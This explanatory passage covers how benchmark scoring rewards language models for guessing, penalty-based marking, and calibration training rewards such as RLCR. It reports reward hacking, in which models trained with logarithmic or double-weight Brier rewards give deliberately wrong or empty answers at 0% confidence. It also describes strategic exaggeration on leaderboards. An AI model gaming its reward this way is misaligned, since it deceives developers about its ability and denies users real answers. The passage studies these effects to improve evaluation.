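Guessing can also change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

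Some questions will always be worth declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will make errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. They turn such a model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Generating valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. The model's error rate is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements.

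Recognition is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Later stages can teach it to abstain, but developers who judge those stages by accuracy will see abstention as a loss.

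### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

An evaluator can remove the incentive to guess by deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The table gives the expected score from answering.

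| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On a four-option test, a penalty of one third of a point for each wrong answer makes blind guessing worthless on average, because the confidence threshold for answering is then 25%. A model that can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing.

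Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, the model should answer when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the one above, with L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues mostly use this version because it is easier to explain. For example, if abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

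Either scheme yields less information than a strictly proper scoring rule, since the evaluator learns only which side of the threshold the model's confidence is on. But it matches what many users want, which is either an answer or "I don't know". The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, because a wrong load limit for a lift could be fatal, while a made-up acronym does little harm.

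### Ten popular evaluations

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four well-known leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, to see how common right-or-wrong marking is. The leaderboards were Stanford's HELM capabilities leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten evaluations give no credit, or practically none, for answering "I don't know".

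The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, and even there the credit is small. Under the marking guide, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Using language models as markers can also encourage bluffing because they sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

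Humanity's Last Exam also asks models for their confidence and reports their calibration error, which was above 70% for most models. Kalai and colleagues don't regard calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, gets a perfect score on it, as it does on the Brier score, but those answers can still mislead users who ignore the confidence figure.

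The team chose the four leaderboards for their influence, so the review doesn't show what share of all benchmarks reward guessing. HELM includes hundreds of other tests, and a few give credit for uncertainty. One is BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell from the information given. But developers mostly advertise their scores on the famous benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much, and want to change how the main benchmarks are marked.

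### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose open rubrics, which are questions that state how correct answers, errors and abstentions are scored. For example, a sentence added to an ordinary benchmark question could state that errors lose 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% credit. A model can then take risks when wrong guesses carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large, as students do in exams.

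The experiment tested whether this marking would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Kalai and colleagues applied this check to four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the table, each arrow points from the score without the check to the score with it.

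| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Score at L = 1, penalty not stated | Score at L = 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's two scores without a rubric imply that it answered about 28% of the questions wrongly. The check reduced this to about 9%, but it also withheld correct answers to 10% of the questions. Accuracy reflects only the 10 points lost. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the 19 points of avoided errors outweigh that loss.

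The middle column shows that the penalty reverses the verdict even when the model doesn't know about it. Stating the penalty lets the unaided models respond to it. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question explained the marking, about as much as it gained from the check alone. Stating the penalty also lets an evaluator test one model at several penalties and see whether the model adjusts.

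When the question stated that there was no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. This check raised accuracy slightly for all four models, for example from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro. The result shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it does not measure the effect of abstaining.

### Below zero at penalties of 3 and 9

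Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a model would have scored by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The question included the marking scheme, and the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid a negative score.

If a model gets a share a of the questions right and a share e wrong, with a penalty of L for each wrong answer, its score is a − Le. This is negative when the share of its answers that are right, a/(a + e), is below the threshold L/(1 + L). The negative scores therefore mean that each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. A model that answered only when its real chance of being right was above the threshold would have scored above zero, barring bad luck.

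Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. That is the natural reading, but a model might also have a fair idea of its chances and fail to act on the rubric. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the models never stated a probability. Marking errors also matter more when the penalty is high. If the marker wrongly rejected 10% of a perfect model's answers, the model would score 0.9 − 9 × 0.1, or zero, at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 3, the marker would have to wrongly reject 25% to bring the score to zero, so marking errors alone are unlikely to explain the results at that penalty.

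All four models scored above zero at a penalty of 1, but that doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can get a positive score by answering many easy questions correctly and guessing at the rest.

The experiment shows that a different metric would favour this remedy on this dataset, but not that developers will adopt the metric. The check also takes three model calls per question instead of one, which a company might not want to pay for. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models on open rubrics. A model might learn to follow a sentence about penalties but keep guessing whenever that sentence is missing.

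That would be a serious weakness because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold. A test without a stated rubric is closer to real use and could also measure whether a model can tell a harmless error from a dangerous one. They also admit that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude. People often hedge, as in "I would guess 1837", and such replies have no obvious place in these three categories.

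### How rankings change when errors cost points

Some evaluators already deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that dropped SWE-Bench Pro. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and abstentions count as zero. Each error therefore carries a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%.

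According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, only three models scored above zero in the first round, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores have since risen a great deal. For much of 2026, the most accurate model did not have the best net score.

| Approximate date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% (net score 20) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 |
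| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% (net score 43) | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Late 2026, new questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

In April, GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy but third on the net score, because it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. The one-point gap in September is too small to mean much.

Accuracy alone can hide large differences between models. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 56% and 55%, but the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer. The net score rose from 13, as reported in VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis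 overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, to 33.

The reverse happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a record accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score.

In October 2026 the firm replaced the questions that had become too easy and reduced the total to 3,000, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67), so a penalty of 1 no longer changes who comes first, though a higher penalty probably would. Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong. With the same answers, it would score 43 at a penalty of 3 and −29 at a penalty of 9. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and at a penalty of 9 it would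 overtake Fable 5.2 even if it got only a fifth of the questions right. Both models might decline more questions if they were told about the higher penalty.

A model can reach a 0% hallucination rate by declining every question, so a low rate is not an achievement in itself. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is probably a very small model, judging by its name.

The rate can also distort a total score that includes it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. VentureBeat reported that each counted for 6.25% in an earlier version, so accuracy now has relatively more weight. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines to answer nine. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then answers one of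 those nine correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60%. The index gains 0.10 points from the higher accuracy and loses 0.14 from the higher hallucination rate, so the total falls even though the model gets one more question right. The net score avoids this problem because it marks each question separately.

Developers publish hallucination figures, but outsiders can't always rely on them. OpenAI included a hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that the rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, while the previous model's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate. That may be so, but readers had no pre-registered plan to check the change against.

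Penalties are harder to design for long tasks, where one document may contain hundreds of claims. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, gives a task zero if the agent's documents contain any material hallucination about the case. In studies by Harvey, the legal AI company behind the tasks, experts often named hallucinations as a main reason for preferring one thorough response over another. The rule discourages unsupported claims, but it doesn't encourage an agent to give up on a task it can't do, because an abandoned task also scores zero. To encourage giving up in such cases, the evaluator would have to score a memo with invented facts lower than a missing memo.

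## Training models with scoring rules as rewards

Developers can use the formulas that score a finished model's confidence as rewards during training. In most training of reasoning models, a program checks the model's answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it does nothing to correct overconfidence.

Models also tend to be overconfident before this training begins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding correctness alone makes the problem worse, because it pushes a model towards giving the same answer to a question nearly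 every time, even after a small change to the question makes that answer wrong.

Damani and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, the model's accuracy was 63.0% and its expected calibration error was 0.37. On six unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy was 53.9% and its calibration error was 0.46. In both cases, the calibration error nearly equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model always claimed 100% confidence.

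Training caused only part of the calibration error. On HotpotQA, the untrained model had an even larger error, 0.53, and training reduced it by raising accuracy from 39.7%. Calibration got worse only on the unfamiliar datasets, where the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues' remedy is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

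R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

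The correctness term is essential, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The theorem extends to other scoring rules if, at every stated confidence q, the reward for correctness is at least as large as the loss for a right answer minus the loss for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so one point for a right answer is just enough. If a developer doubles the weight of the Brier term, an honest model's expected reward is 2p² − p, where p is the probability that its answer is right. This is negative when p is between 0 and 50%.

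### Why the logarithmic score fails as a reward

With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). An honest model then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under each of the three rewards. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero under all of them.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Double-weight Brier | Logarithmic |
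|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Tan and colleagues put the break-even point for the logarithmic reward at about 64.8%. If the model's best answer is less likely than that to be correct, the model earns a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. A larger reward for correctness lowers the break-even point but can't remove it, because at confidence q the loss for a correct answer exceeds the loss for a wrong one by ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

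Whether models learn to exploit this depends on the task. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. It can also give an invalid answer, −1, with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic reward chose −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and no correct predictions. With the RLCR reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward did little harm. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and the model showed no sign of making errors deliberately.

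Tan and colleagues (July 2026) compared reward functions and found the problem on ordinary datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double-weight Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
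| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double-weight Brier reward, the model gave 16% fewer correct answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. The larger drop on hard questions follows from the arithmetic, because they more often fall below the break-even point. Late in training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Such replies do users little harm, but the model also stopped attempting questions it would often have got right, so it could no longer learn from attempting them.

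Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the double-weight Brier reward barely reduced accuracy. Tan and colleagues don't yet know what determines which outcome occurs.

They also tested dividing the logarithmic term by about 5.3, which confines the problem to answers with roughly a 1% chance or less of being right. With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

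### The link with credit for abstaining

The RLCR reward is closely related to the marking schemes that give credit for "I don't know". Suppose abstaining earns t points, an error 0 and a correct answer 1. An evaluator draws t at random between 0 and 1, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence q is at least t. For thresholds up to q the model earns y, and for thresholds above q it earns t. Its average score is

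qy + (1 − q²)/2 = ½(1 + 2qy − q²) = ½(1 + R).

The last step uses y² = y, which reduces the RLCR reward to 2qy − q². For a correct answer at 80% confidence, the average is 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98, and R is 0.96.

Wu, Liu and colleagues derived this link in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using slightly different scores: 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. These are the scores above, doubled and reduced by 1, and their average over t is R. RLCR therefore trains a model for users with every tolerance for error, weighted equally.

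Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to very low and very high thresholds, which produces a capped form of the logarithmic reward without the incentive to fail. Tan and colleagues prove that under the reward from any non-negative weighting, a model never gains by making deliberate errors. Conversely, every reward with this property is a weighted average of this kind, apart from a fixed bonus for right answers and a constant.

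A more direct approach is to state a threshold in each question and train the model to follow it, as with an open rubric. Wu and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter model, but its refusals hardly varied with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute the failure largely to the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so the model gets the same signal whether an error loses a tenth of a point or nine points.

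He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. Training on open rubrics can therefore work, at least in a small model, although accuracy still fell short of the 90% requested.

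### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

For the main RLCR experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and its confidence in the answer. They ran a second experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems. "Separate classifier" in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers are right.

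| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: ordinary with separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
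| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: fine-tuning, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Its calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error. That model would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the RLCR model. In about 69% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the RLCR model was more confident in the right one, compared with 50% by chance. On mathematics, the separate classifier did better on this measure, with 78% against 67%, but it requires running a second model.

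Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, which cut its answers from 249 tokens to 113.

For the variant in the last row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before applying RLCR. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%. Reading the outputs, they found that the model often worked out the right answer but then entered an arbitrary number as its final answer, apparently a habit from the mathematics training. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss was due to formatting. Calibration error rose slightly, to 0.21.

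The method helped less with a newer model. On Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Variations on the reward

The Brier score penalises overconfidence and excessive caution equally. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards for developers who would rather penalise overconfidence more. One gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer at 90% confidence loses 1.40 points instead of 0.81 under the Brier score. Across three small models, harsher penalties for overconfidence generally led to more caution.

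Under this harsher reward, as under RLCR, a model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. But the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath-103K was 23–33%, depending on difficulty, compared with 39–53% after ordinary training. The theorems identify the policy with the highest reward, but training may not find it.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, March 2026) extended RLCR to several answers. The model lists three candidates with a confidence for each, and the reward is the number of correct candidates minus the average squared error of the confidences. This suits medical diagnosis, where a doctor may want to keep several possibilities in mind. On a diagnosis dataset, the average number of correct diagnoses in three attempts rose from 0.65 with ordinary RLCR to 0.77, and the calibration error for the top answer was about the same (0.01 against 0.02).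 However, the top answer was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%.

On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the extension raised the calibration error for the top answer from 0.13 to 0.31. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time.

Wu and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in each step of a solution but rewarded only the final result, so they had to combine the steps' confidences into one number. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence. If a ten-step solution is wrong and the model gave every step 80% confidence, the product is 11%, which looks sensible for a wrong solution. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step, and this improved calibration for individual steps.

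### When confidence sticks to a few values

Several groups have since found that RLCR leaves models using only a handful of confidence values. He et al. reran the training, and their model stated confidence only in multiples of 10%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt on a 14-billion-parameter model in which average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so they conclude only that calibration was not easy to achieve.

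Wang and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence values it tries. If it almost never states 30%, it gets almost no training signal that 30% would have received a higher reward. They show that training pushes the model towards each value in proportion to how often the model already states it. To correct this, they first fine-tune the model on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence. Each example's target is halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the result of that particular attempt. Adding this step improved calibration for all five training methods they tried.

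Coarse confidence values matter most to a user who can accept few errors. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) measured the largest share of a model's answers that a user could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%. For an RLCR model on mathematics, the share was 0.8%, even though 73.1% of its answers were right. If a model gives its top confidence value to many answers, more than 5% of which are wrong, no confidence cut-off can select a group that meets the 5% limit.

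Their alternative pools the answers to many questions and finds, for each of several error limits, the confidence cut-off that would keep errors within that limit. It then rewards right answers with confidence above the cut-off and wrong answers with confidence below it, and adds a bonus for varied confidence scores. The share rose to 42.4% with the same accuracy. After training on HotpotQA, it rose from 12.3% to 23.6% on unfamiliar tasks. But the cut-off reward is not a proper scoring rule, because for any fixed cut-off, an answer that is more likely right than wrong earns the most at 100% confidence. The resulting scores may therefore be more useful for ranking answers than as estimates of probability.

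### Frontier models and unfamiliar questions

The largest model in these training experiments has 30 billion parameters, and none of the experiments shows whether the developers of the strongest models use such rewards. Wu and colleagues did ask several leading models of 2025 to state their confidence, and compared them with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on mathematics with the RLCR reward. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions. The calibration errors are calculated with a smoothed version of the usual measure.

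| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 44% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.43 | 55% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29% | 0.63 | 6% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR reward | 40% | 0.18 | 6% | 0.46 |

GPT-5 was fairly well calibrated on both tests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was far too confident. For newer models, the nearest evidence is the hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, which record only whether a model answers, not its stated confidence.

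The small model's training carried over only partly to SimpleQA, which has a different kind of question. Its calibration error fell by almost half, and Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill. The model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its average confidence must still have been roughly 50% when it was right only 6% of the time.

Other studies also find that training with scoring rules makes stated confidence better calibrated on unfamiliar questions, but not reliable. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.20 on unfamiliar tasks for RLCR and 0.50 for ordinary training, close to the original results. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are often high in absolute terms, and that their model may assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. When Wang and colleagues moved an RLCR model from one mathematics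 test to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

The worst case comes from He and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter model with RLCR as a comparison for their own method. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 8.9% of the time. They used its stated confidence to decide which answers to keep at ten target accuracies from 0% to 90%, and the accuracy of the kept answers fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average. A model with the same accuracy that never abstained would have done about as well. Their own method did no better on this test.

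The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average reward over the training questions. A model that learns "I am usually right about questions like these" can earn a high reward in training and still be badly overconfident on harder ones. The problem also affects models that output probabilities directly instead of writing them as text. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, trained a small classifier of this kind with scoring rules, then used synthetic data to fit a correction to its confidence. On a public dataset of user requests, the correction raised the logarithmic loss from 0.12 to 0.23. They recommend refitting the correction for each new domain, which requires some questions from that domain with known answers.

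## When a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that a forecaster wants the best expected score and can't influence the event. Anyone who compares forecasters by their scores also assumes that the questions were equally hard, that the recorded outcomes were right and that nobody knew them in advance. These assumptions can all fail in forecasting tests, where people or models give probabilities for events such as elections and price changes.

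### Contests with one prize

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and only the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 90% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Exaggerating raises the forecaster's expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.33, but a worse score has no penalty beyond missing the prize.

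*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters then look overconfident, although a reader who knows about the incentive can adjust for it.

Real contestants do behave strategically. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. The winner modelled both the games and rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

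Adding questions weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, because small exaggerations still improve a forecaster's chance of winning. Suppose the ten forecasters face 100 independent events, each with a 60% chance of happening. If nine report honestly, a forecaster who always reports 90% beats them only if more than 75 events happen, which is very unlikely. But one who always reports 65% needs only 63, which happens about 30% of the time, three times the 10% chance of winning by reporting honestly.

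Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasters have better odds. In a contest with n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(R_i − the average R of the others),

where R is 1 minus the Brier score. Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules* (2004) had already used the idea of paying forecasters relative to the others' average. Since forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score. In the example, reporting 90% lowers the chance of winning from 10% to 9.1%.

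The drawback is that the winner is nearly random. With n contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning, or 20% with ten. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but slowly. If two forecasters' average Brier scores differ by 0.02, the better one wins 51% of the lotteries and needs about 6,800 events for a 95% chance of winning the prize. This version also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent. An organiser could instead pay every forecaster according to their score, but one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer.

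### Leaderboards and correlated bets

First place on a public leaderboard is also a prize, because a developer can advertise it. Most leaderboards use hundreds of questions, which would leave little room for exaggeration if the questions were independent, but often they aren't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that has to forecast American politics in 2025 from September 2024, when many answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest system averages over both possibilities, while one that assumes a winner has roughly an even chance of doing extremely well.

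They illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin determines whether every toss in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster who hasn't seen the hidden coin says 50% each time and has a logarithmic loss of 0.69 per toss. A forecaster who always says two thirds has a loss of 0.64 per toss if the hidden coin favours heads and 0.87 if it favours tails. This forecaster's average loss is worse (0.75), but still beats the honest forecaster's about half the time. If another contestant always says one third, the honest forecaster almost never comes first. Adding tosses doesn't help, because the hidden coin is tossed only once.

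A developer with two entries could bet in opposite directions and be fairly sure that one would rank high. This would exploit the leaderboard much as private testing did on Chatbot Arena. Luck can also decide the ranking when nobody intends to gamble, because among many models with different biases, the top one is probably one whose bias happened to suit the period. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models make such bets, since the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with one another.

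They propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that any one election's unknown result can affect the answers in only one period. This can take years with future events. Using past events is quicker, but the answers may leak to the forecasters.

### Adjusting for difficult questions

A forecaster can also get a better average by choosing easy questions. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance and 0.24 on events with a 60% chance. A beginner who answers only the first kind will therefore look about five times as good as an expert who answers only the second. This comparison is unfair even if both report honest probabilities, so *An IRT forecasting model* calls the average Brier score "content dependent".

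Making everyone answer the same questions solves this problem, but the average score still weights skills unevenly. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers every question about the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10.

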